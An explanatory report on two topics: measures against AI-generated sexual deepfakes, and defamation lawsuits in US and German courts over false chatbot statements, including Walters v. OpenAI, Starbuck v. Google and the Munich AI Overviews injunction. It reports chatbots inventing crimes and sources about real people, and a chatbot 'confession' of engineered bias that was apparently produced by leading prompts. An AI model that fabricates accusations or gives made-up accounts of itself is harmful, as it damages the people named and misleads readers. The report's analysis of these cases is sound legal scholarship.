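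StopNCII's participants at the end of 2025 included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, Bing, Bluesky, OnlyFans and the pornography company Aylo, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. Neowin reported that Google has also announced a partnership. StopNCII does not cover encrypted messages or sites that haven't joined, which include many of the sites that specialise in sexual deepfakes. It also identifies videos using MD5, which recognises only exact copies, so even a small change to the file prevents a match.

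By late 2025 people had used StopNCII to protect 2 million images, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. It is less clear how much abuse the service has prevented. When it covered only 500,000 images and videos, it had blocked more than 10,000 attempts to post them, or about one for every 50 protected, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Perhaps nobody tried to post most of the others, or perhaps people posted them where StopNCII doesn't operate.

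Ofcom, the British communications regulator, considers the evidence for hash matching good enough to recommend wider use. Its *Statement* (2026) advises certain online services to use hash matching for intimate images, with a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

### Models that people download

A downloaded model keeps the effects of filtered training data or concept erasure, but upload checks and output classifiers may not come with it. For example, Yang and colleagues tested two closely related versions of Qwen. Alibaba's own service blocked about 62% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures, while the version anyone can download blocked none.

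Users can also retrain the model or give it an add-on file made from as few as 20 photographs of a particular person, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan.

After a model is released, the sites that host it have more control than its developer, especially if they also run it. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million models and 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where visitors can use a model without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin had a language model review the code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the user's photo or request.

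The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week, they collected 1,081 different submissions. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. But they did not record who sent each request, so a few persistent users could have raised the share.

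Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when journalists asked about models made to depict real people, a spokesperson said the company was always working to identify such content and invited them to report it. Hugging Face has more than a million Spaces, so relying on reports is slow. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce sexualised images of a real person. Hugging Face could run a similar test before making a Space public and repeat it after each change.

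### App stores, search engines and payment firms

App stores can remove apps that advertise nudification, but other apps can do the same without advertising it. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested 155 apps that let users put one person's face on another person's body. The test images were AI-generated faces and nude bodies. About 70% of the apps had no technical safeguard against nude images (80% of those from Apple's store and 59% of those from Google's).

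None of these apps described itself as a nudification tool, so a reviewer who read only the descriptions would have found nothing wrong. Apple and Google could run the researchers' test, which needs only four pairs of images, before approving an app. A developer could remove the safeguard after approval, so the stores would have to repeat the test.

Search engines can make existing images harder to find. In its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), Ofcom recommends hash matching for large general search services too. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result from a website once authorities have seized it, so that victims don't have to report each page. This would have removed the dead links they found in their audit, which still connected politicians' names with pornography.

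Payment firms could refuse to serve an app until its operator showed that the app blocked nude images of real people. That would put pressure on paid apps but have no effect on free tools such as those on Hugging Face.

### Protecting a photo before posting it

Some researchers have developed software meant to let people protect their own photos. It adds noise that is too faint for people to notice but is designed to confuse an AI image editor. If someone later tries to undress the person in the photo, the edit should fail.

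Qiwei and colleagues tested four such methods on AI-generated pictures of 648 clothed adults, using an editor that repaints a selected area of a picture. They scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less nudity and exposed skin. Only AdvPaint worked well, scoring 0.951 compared with 0.489 for unprotected pictures, and only when the area the attacker selected exactly matched the area the protection was designed for.

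People who post photos can't know exactly which area an attacker will select. When the selected area was seven pixels wider, AdvPaint's score fell to 0.739, and when it was 31 pixels wider, the score fell to 0.283. Qiwei and colleagues call this a collapse, which is fair for the larger change. Unprotected photos scored only 0.146 under the same conditions, so the protection still helped a great deal at seven pixels.

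The score also doesn't reflect that three of the methods made the face much harder for recognition software to match with the original, even when the body was nude. This could reduce the harm from a picture that spreads without a name, but it helps less against a classmate or former partner who tells everyone whose photo it was.

These results probably overstate the protection available in practice. The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model that the protections were designed to defeat, and newer editing models may respond differently to the noise. An attacker can also weaken the protection by processing a photo before editing it. When a new model comes out, someone who has posted a protected photo can't update the copies other people have saved. She also has no control over photos of her that friends, employers and schools post without protection.

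## When is an AI company liable for defamation in the United States?

An AI company can be liable for defamation in the United States if its product makes a false and damaging claim about someone and the company was at fault. So far, plaintiffs have found this hard to prove. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine American lawsuits over AI output by June 2026. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages in a defamation case about a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. The main rulings of 2026 did not award damages either, but they allowed several cases against Google to continue.

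### The elements of defamation

A plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, communicated it to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. A chatbot's output raises new questions about almost all of these elements. States also word the test differently. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists five elements under Delaware law, including that the recipient understood the statement's damaging meaning.

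| Element | In a newspaper case | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | The paper reports that a treasurer stole money | Do readers take an answer as fact if the product warns of mistakes? |
| About the plaintiff | The article names the treasurer | The answer may merge two people who share a name |
| Communicated to someone else | Thousands of subscribers can read it | Each user may get a different answer, and only the company may have a record |
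| Fault | The editor ignored evidence that the story was wrong | Nobody at the company read the sentence first |
| Harm | The treasurer loses her job | An employer may never mention what a chatbot told him |

To be defamatory, a statement must reach someone other than the person it accuses. Lawyers call this "publication", but one recipient is enough, so an AI system's answer in a private chat can count.

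### Fault when nobody read the sentence

A private individual usually has to prove at least negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable publisher would have taken. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require spite, but it must be proved by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

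A court can ask what a newspaper's reporter and editor believed about a false accusation because both read it before publication, but the first person to see a chatbot's answer is usually the user. American law also has no test for whether software knows that its words are false, so courts ask what people at the company knew. Adams wrote that actual malice must be "brought home" to the individuals in the organisation responsible for the publication. On The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh similarly argued about Starbuck's complaint that the company must have the guilty knowledge, not the AI.

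AI companies know that their models sometimes invent things, but that is different from knowing that a specific claim about a specific person is false. Plaintiffs have tried to prove the specific knowledge by criticising how the company built the product, by showing that they had complained, and in one case by quoting an admission the chatbot generated.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, who hosts radio programmes about gun rights, was the foundation's treasurer and had embezzled its money. Walters had never held that job, and the lawsuit did not accuse him of anything, according to 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of AI defamation cases.

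Riehl was unusually well placed to spot the mistake because he sat on the foundation's board, had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

Walters sued OpenAI anyway. In January 2024 the Georgia court refused to dismiss the case early, according to Walters's later brief to Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

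Cason found that the answer had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as stating "actual facts" without checking. Such a reader would have seen repeated warnings and known that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". Riehl himself did not believe the answer.

**Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault.** He offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken, or that OpenAI had taken fewer. OpenAI's expert witness described its efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading", and Walters called no one to dispute this. He argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, under which a company is liable however careful it was. She also found that Walters was a public figure,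 since by his own account his programme reached 1.2 million people every 15 minutes, and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice.

Walters could not recover damages. He conceded in his deposition (sworn testimony before trial) that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Some defamation plaintiffs can recover presumed damages without proving a loss, but Walters had admitted that he had none. For presumed damages, he would also have needed to prove actual malice, because the false claim concerned a matter of public interest.

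### How far Walters reaches

A Georgia trial court's decision does not bind other judges, in Georgia or elsewhere. 蕃新聞 had found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026, so a higher court may never review the decision.

The ruling on defamatory meaning depends heavily on Riehl's particular circumstances. Suppose an employer types in a job applicant's name, reads that she was convicted of theft, and hires someone else. The employer has seen the same warnings as Riehl but has no seat on a foundation's board and no reason to doubt the answer. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes OpenAI's win to its disclaimers together with Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. It is unclear whether the disclaimers alone would have been enough. If they are, lawsuits over hallucinations have no future, as Eric Goldman's blog points out.

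OpenAI had pressed for an even broader rule. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company suggested that nobody can really treat ChatGPT's output as fact because it is "probabilistic". But readers respond to what a sentence means, however it was produced. Volokh, quoted by UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), compares AI output to gossip, which people know is unreliable but which can still ruin someone and lead to a successful lawsuit. A general warning is also weak because it appears with every answer, true or false, so readers can't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

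Disclaimers may protect companies less as people rely more on AI. Tedone, a reputation lawyer writing for Inforrm, expects it to become harder to assume that users won't take an answer as fact. The recipient's disbelief would also have mattered less in Delaware, since Adams held that the state does not require proof that anyone believed the statement.

The ruling on fault applies more widely, because Cason's objection to strict liability does not depend on who read the answer. Plaintiffs can work around it by calling their own expert to testify, for instance, that a careful company would check any accusation of crime against the source cited for it. Eric Goldman's blog warns that judging care by industry practice favours OpenAI, which is large enough to set that practice, over smaller competitors. The ruling on damages is the least useful to other defendants, since plaintiffs who have lost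 a job or a contract will rarely concede that they suffered no harm.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a filmmaker and conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In April 2025 he sued Meta because its chatbot had said he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucination in AI. No judge ruled on the case, so it did not clarify the law for companies that make chatbots.

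Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs that he dates between 14 August and 17 October of that year. According to the list in Adams's opinion, Google's AI products stated that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He says Google's AI also made up the sources it cited. Google did not argue that any of the outputs were true.

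In December 2023, the conservative activist Starbuck complained that Bard, Google's first chatbot, had linked him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution. That complaint is background to his defamation suit against Google, since none of the 22 outputs he is suing over is from that period. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) nonetheless presents the case as one about Bard.

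On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In Delaware the plaintiff then needs only a possible route to winning, whereas a federal court would require a plausible one. Adams did not decide what Google's products showed people or whether Google is liable. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion with Volokh, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive.

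Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the outputs. He had mentioned his children, his colleagues and two unnamed people who approached him in 2025, one of whom seemed to believe that Starbuck had joined the riot. Adams thought that was enough for now, though Starbuck's lawyer admitted that they would eventually need the two people's names. Google also relied on its disclaimers and on Walters. Adams answered that the Georgia court in Walters had evidence of which warnings the user saw, and that she had no such evidence.

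The parties disagreed about whether Delaware or Tennessee law applies. Tennessee does not presume damages, but it accepts emotional distress as harm, and Starbuck described his fear that someone would attack him or his family over crimes he had not committed. The claim therefore survived under either state's law.

### A chatbot's confession as evidence

Both sides agreed, for the purposes of this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. He relies partly on output from Google's AI to do so. He alleges that this output described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it included an acknowledgment that the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users.

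Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly lies about him. It also suggested that he had manipulated the chatbot into giving the answer. Adams would not assume either point in Google's favour before discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant documents. She considered it possible that the AI could examine its own programming, had found the bias there, and had reported it accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not disregard it without discovery.

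There are good reasons to give such a confession almost no weight at trial. A language model writes about itself the way it writes about anyone else, by producing likely text. It ordinarily has no access to its designers' emails or to other people's conversations. If a user keeps asking why it was built to lie about conservatives, a confession is a likely reply. A model that can invent a newspaper article can just as easily invent the figure of 2,843,917, even though the number looks as if it came from a database.

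A model's account of its own tendencies, even if accurate, would not show why it has them. A bias learned from the training data and one deliberately added by an engineer might produce identical answers, but only the deliberate one would be evidence of actual malice.

The chatbot probably had no data showing whether its confession was true. This is a better objection than Google's point about inconsistency, since a source can be wrong about one subject and right about another. Discovery can test it, because Google's records would show whether the product had access to usage data, what Starbuck typed before the confession, and how many users received a false answer about him. Someone could also ask the same chatbot, in the same leading way, whether Google had engineered it to smear a progressive activist. If it gave a similar answer, the original confession would have no value as evidence.

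Adams's refusal to reject the theory makes sense under Delaware's rule, which gave her little discretion to decide what was likely. But if a confession alone were enough to get a case past this stage, anyone who kept prompting a chatbot until it produced one could put its developer through expensive discovery. Adams also relied on the fact that Starbuck had complained to Google.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

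Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Isanti, Minnesota, has the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. In September 2024 its employees found that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed, though the attorney general had sued other solar businesses in 2022.

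According to Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), none of the four web pages cited in the summary supported the claim. One was the attorney general's announcement of the 2022 case, which listed ten parties and did not mention Wolf River. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name, so someone looking for its phone number could have read the accusation.

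Customers did believe the false claim. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024, and that former customers blamed what they had found on Google. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract on 5 March 2025 even though the chief executive had told them the claim was false. Volokh considers this case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River has specific financial losses and does not appear to be a public figure. If the court agrees that Wolf River is not a public figure, the company will have to prove negligence rather than actual malice.

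Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. It will have to show that the false summary caused the cancellations, and Google may argue that some customers left for other reasons.

Google tried to transfer the case to federal court in June 2025, but a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026. Google had 30 days to act after receiving a letter on 14 March 2025 that stated the $24.7 million figure, but it took nearly three months. 蕃新聞 could find no state ruling on the merits as of 15 November.

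### Other cases now in the courts

James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative whose story was dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews showed users a claim that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of his case to go ahead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Federal courts expect more from a complaint than Delaware's do, so this ruling makes the outcome of Starbuck's case look less like a product of Delaware's lenient rules.

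In two lawsuits, against Google and X, Sergii Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and Grok told users a court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had accused him of fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registering them. The court found against him only on registration, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that people often sue newspapers over this sort of exaggeration. A judge can compare the output with the court record, which is simpler than working out where an invented crime came from.

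| Case | What the output allegedly stated | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host embezzled from a charity | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist joined the Capitol riot | Settlement in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss in July 2026 |
| Wolf River v. Google | The state was suing a solar company | Back in state court since January 2026 |
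| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative was serving life for murder | Amended complaint in October 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google; Grybniak v. X | A court found a businessman responsible for fraud | Both lawsuits filed by June 2026 |

Jeffery Battle complained that Bing had merged him with a convicted man of nearly the same name, and the dispute went to private arbitration, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026). The case is therefore unlikely to produce a ruling that other people can use.

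### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a man defames his neighbour on Facebook, she can sue him but generally not Meta. The protection does not cover content that the service is even partly responsible for creating.

The argument that Section 230 covers chatbots is that they rearrange what other people have written. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive channel for users' material. The comparison is shaky because *Taamneh* was about aiding terrorism and did not interpret Section 230, and because Twitter's algorithm chose which posts to show without writing any of them. Collin Walke, a data-privacy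 lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), still expects courts to extend Section 230's protection as far as they can.

Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that the "remix" argument should fail whenever the false claim did not exist until the chatbot produced it. It also cites Volokh's observation that people, too, build sentences from words they have come across before. In *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh argues that a company whose program assembles a defamatory text word by word has materially contributed to what makes the text unlawful. This seems the better reading of the statute. The attorney general never accused Wolf River of anything, so Google cannot attribute the accusation to another author.

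Some outputs are harder to classify. Suppose a forum post falsely accuses a nurse of stealing drugs. A search engine that links to the post has strong protection. An AI summary that quotes the post and attributes the quotation has a reasonable claim to the same protection. If the summary drops the attribution and states the theft as a fact, the company has added something of its own. If the summary says the nurse was convicted, which the post never mentioned, the company has created the worst part of the accusation.

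Courts have only begun to decide whether Section 230 protects generative AI. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a court refused in March 2026 to apply the law to advertisements on Facebook because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write them, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. The plaintiffs later lost for an unrelated reason. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply the law to generative AI at the dismissal stage. OpenAI beat Walters on other grounds, and Google did not raise Section 230 when it moved to dismiss Starbuck's case, so neither ruling settles whether the law covers an accusation invented by an AI system.

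Congress could settle whether AI companies are immune from liability for what their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that they are not, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, Fortune reported.

### Telling the company

Complaining to the company is the most promising way to prove fault, because the company then knows about a specific error, not just that models make mistakes. Volokh argues that a company can be liable even under the actual malice standard if it learns that its software keeps producing a specific false claim about someone and does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. He also thinks that private individuals who can prove their losses could sue over a negligent design without having complained first. But they would have to show what a better design would have been, probably with experts, who cost much more than documenting a complaint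 with a dated email.

Starbuck sent Google's legal department written complaints on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 outputs came later. The court has not seen the letters, but Adams accepted that they might have described the same false claims and reached people who could have stopped them. She left both questions to discovery. She also would not assume that a company's lawyers have no responsibility for what its AI publishes.

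The letters' contents matter a great deal because the outputs keep changing. The claim about the Capitol riot appears four times in Starbuck's list, so a letter that identified it would be strong evidence about the later repetitions. It would be much weaker evidence about the shooting claim, which appears only once, in October, because Google could hardly have foreseen that claim from a complaint about a riot. Keene's position is simpler because he alleges that AI Overviews still included the claim that he had a life sentence in June 2026, more than a year after it first appeared and long after he had told Google it was wrong.

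A useful complaint would therefore quote the output, give the date and the question that produced it, and include proof that the output is false, such as a court record. A denial alone is not enough, because guilty people also deny accusations. If a denial could make a company liable, the company's safest response would be to block whatever anyone objected to, and a convicted fraudster could have accurate statements about his conviction blocked just by denying them.

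Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority for requiring that at this stage, but the question will arise again at trial. A company can at least filter out the specific accusation, and one that did not try would find it hard to argue that its response was reasonable.

### When a user orders the lie and publishes it

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a realistic news story in which his former business partner steals from a children's charity. He knows the theft never happened, but he posts the story online. Although software chose the words, he has knowingly published a false statement of fact, so his partner could prove even actual malice against him.

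The partner's case against the AI company is much weaker. The company delivered the text only to the man, who knew it was untrue, much as Riehl did, and the damage came from his decision to post it. The company could also invoke Section 230 more justifiably than in a hallucination case because the user came up with the accusation, although any details the model added would still be its own. Google hinted at this defence when its spokesperson responded to Starbuck's lawsuit by saying that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading", according to PPC Land. The full conversation is therefore crucial evidence, and often only the user and the company have it.

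People who repeat a hallucination in good faith can be liable too. In *Defamation by AI*, Fuller (2026) warns that claims against them could surge, even if AI companies keep winning. A post from the think tank AEI (2025) similarly argues that someone whom ChatGPT defames to a journalist has little chance of winning against OpenAI, but a better chance against a newspaper that prints the claim. The newspaper's readers have not seen ChatGPT's warnings, and they expect a reporter to have checked the claim. The person defamed then has someone to sue, but liability falls on the user who trusted the product rather than the company that made it.

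Some products do not fit that division between the company that writes and the user who publishes. Grok, for example, posts its replies on X from its own account. A user who asked it for a false accusation would share the blame, but he would not be the only publisher, and most people reading the reply would not know it was false.

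## How do European courts and data protection law treat false AI statements about people?

A German court can order an AI company to stop spreading a false claim about someone without first deciding whether the company was careless. Courts in Hamburg and Munich have issued such orders against xAI and Google. People in Europe can also rely on data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Complaints about chatbots under that law have moved much more slowly.

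### Stopping a false claim and getting compensation

German law protects reputation through the general right of personality, which courts derive from the constitution. If someone unlawfully infringes that right and is likely to do it again, the injured person can demand an injunction under sections 1004 and 823 of the Civil Code. The Munich Regional Court confirmed on 28 May 2026 that this claim does not depend on fault (LG München I, 2026).

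Compensation is a separate claim under section 823, and the injured person has to show that the defendant acted intentionally or negligently and caused a loss. An injunction would not bring back the business that Wolf River Electric says it lost, but it would suit someone like Walters better, because a German court can grant one without proof of fault or financial loss.

German courts also normally require the defendant to prove that a factual statement is true if it damages someone's reputation. A teacher whom a chatbot accuses of touching a pupil could hardly prove that it never happened, so this rule might decide her case.

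The Hamburg and Munich orders were interim injunctions, which a court can issue before a full trial on limited evidence, such as a sworn statement. A company that violates one faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of its managers for up to six months. A court can impose these penalties only if the company was at fault for the violation.

Under English defamation law, too, the claimant does not usually have to prove fault, and a defendant who relies on the truth of a statement has to prove it. But the statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation.

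### Grok's claim about Campact

On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that, according to the post, got a high share of its money from the federal government. The post cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. But Campact is financed by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

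The Hamburg Regional Court prohibited the claim on 23 September without a hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025). It treated the claim as false because Campact denied receiving any state money and xAI, which had a chance to respond, offered nothing to support the claim. The court held xAI responsible because it ran the account and had adopted the AI's statements by presenting them there.

The judges did not accept that people discount a post because an AI wrote it. They noted that users will give Grok's answers particular weight because its self-description presents them as based on facts. Relying on this self-description is sounder than relying on the chatbot's confession in Starbuck's lawsuit against Google, because the self-description can influence readers even if it is wrong.

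The Hamburg court's order against xAI is a few paragraphs long and covers a single post. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court could apply ordinary German press law because the post was public. Heise online reported that xAI could still challenge the order and that the main proceedings were pending.

In March 2026, reports appeared of a Hamburg ruling that chatbot operators are liable for false statements the public can see. They almost certainly concern the September order in Campact's case and add nothing to it. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the same facts, involving Grok, X and a German association's supposed government funding. Its AI-generated summary misstates a ban on one post as a general rule.

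### Google's overview of a Munich publisher

The German cases against Google concern AI Overviews, the same feature that Wolf River is suing over in Minnesota. In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons about an overview on medical procedures. According to PPC Land, the court found that the text was not false when read in full, but accepted that Google could be liable for an overview that was objectively wrong. A person who objects to one sentence therefore has to consider whether the rest of the answer corrects it.

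The Munich case began with a search on 20 January 2026 for the name of a publisher's online shop and *Betrugsmasche* ("fraud scheme"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent name changes to avoid recognition, and advised readers to be extremely careful.

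The overview connected the publisher with other companies, but none of the linked pages did. The first source it cited, a law firm's article warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher. Google's system had apparently treated separate companies as one.

The publisher and a subsidiary tried to get the text removed before they went to court:

- On 2 February their lawyers wrote to Google. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used.
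- On 10 February another search produced an overview with much the same content.
- On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google later showed different overviews, one of which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that the new overviews removed any risk of repetition. The judges disagreed, because Google had not signed a binding promise to stop that carried a penalty for breaking it, and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

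The injunction prohibits most of the disputed claims and is not limited to Germany. German injunctions normally also cover statements with essentially the same content, which matters because an AI system rarely repeats its exact wording.

### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has given search engines considerable protection. In 2018 it held that they need to act only after someone reports a specific and obvious violation, because they can't check every page they list and the internet would be unusable without them. The court had earlier held that a search engine is responsible for its autocomplete suggestions, though normally only once it knows of a possible violation.

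The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. They reasoned that overviews are useful but not essential, because people can already navigate the internet with ordinary links. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with its source pages. And unlike an autocomplete suggestion, which proposes a question, an overview "formulates its own answer" (Munich Regional Court I, *Final Judgment*, 2026, English translation).

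The judges called the text Google's own for two main reasons. The AI had summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings, down to the advice at the end. Above all, it had made claims that the results did not contain. Google chose to offer the AI and controls its algorithms, so it had to accept responsibility for what the AI produced.

The invented claims are the more convincing reason to treat an AI summary as its provider's own statement, because no one else wrote them. If rewording alone were enough, almost every AI summary would qualify. The Munich court came close to accepting that when it held that Google had adopted as its own even the complaints it took from customer reviews, because the overview did not repeat them word for word.

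Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result about overviews that named a company's perfumes alongside cheaper imitations. According to *KI Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court found that users would see the text as a search format based on other websites. But that was a trademark case, which depended on whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and the overviews largely matched the search results. SKW Schwarz concludes that a provider's risk grows as an answer moves further from its sources. On that view, a person whom an overview falsely calls a convicted thief has a strong claim if no source mentions a conviction. The outcome is harder to predict if the overview accurately summarises a malicious blog post.

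Google also could not use the exemption for hosts in the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects companies that merely store what others provide. Google had done more than that, and the Act in any case allows courts to order a company to end a violation. The judges were also concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that took some checking to disprove, because the publisher could not sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made.

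### Source links, AI labels and earlier complaints

The text appeared under the heading "Overview with AI", with links to web pages. Google argued that sensible users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that the possibility of readers disproving a false statement with more research does not excuse the person who made it. German courts already apply this rule to headlines, since some people read only the front page. The overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

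PPC Land describes this as a rejection of the AI label. The judges did find the label insufficient, but it was a heading that identified the text as AI-generated and didn't warn about a particular claim. A note that none of the sources confirms an accusation might change how readers understand it, though a company able to add that note could also leave the accusation out. The Georgia court in Walters gave general warnings much more weight, but it was considering their effect on one unusually well-informed reader.

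It is less clear whether Google would have been liable if nobody had complained. The judges thought a duty to check the text only after a complaint might be worth considering, but they didn't need to decide because the publisher had complained by email and through the form. They rejected the idea that Google would have to act only if the violation was obvious. A documented complaint is therefore as useful in Germany as in an American lawsuit.

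### Complaints that nobody had proved

The judges treated the claims in the overview as false for the purposes of the case because Google had the burden of proof and had not met it, so the judgment does not establish that everything in the overview was untrue. Google pointed to reviews and forum posts in which customers described missing deliveries, unjustified reminders and poor service, but the judges said anonymous reviews did not show that the complaints were accurate.

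This protects people who can't disprove an accusation, but it may also remove true criticism. A customer who has waited months for a magazine knows whether it came, but Google can't tell from the customer's review. If other courts follow Munich, Google's safest course would be to leave unproven complaints out of its overviews and only link to them. Readers could still find the complaints, so the loss would be modest.

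The judges also gave less protection to opinions produced by an AI. They classed the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects even if it is harsh. But this opinion rested on false factual claims, and because an algorithm had generated it, the judges considered it mainly part of Google's business and not the expression of anyone's conviction. They paid little attention to readers' possible interest in a warning.

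Google won on two points. The court refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a certain debt collection company, because the publisher had not shown that the claim was false and it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The court also refused to ban the statement that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it found that neither overview contained that statement. This finding looks mistaken, since the first overview, reproduced in the German text of LG München I, ends with almost exactly those words.

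The ruling is preliminary. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". Digital Policy Alert's technology policy tracker, *Germany*, still listed the injunction as in force in July. No decision on the appeal has been reported.

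### Private individuals and private chats

Campact is an association, and the Munich plaintiffs were companies. A private individual should have at least as strong a claim, because German courts developed the right of personality to protect people and only later extended part of it to organisations. The individual still has to be recognisable. The Munich publisher's subsidiary met that test even though its name appeared only in brackets, but someone with a common name might have to show that readers would connect the answer with them.

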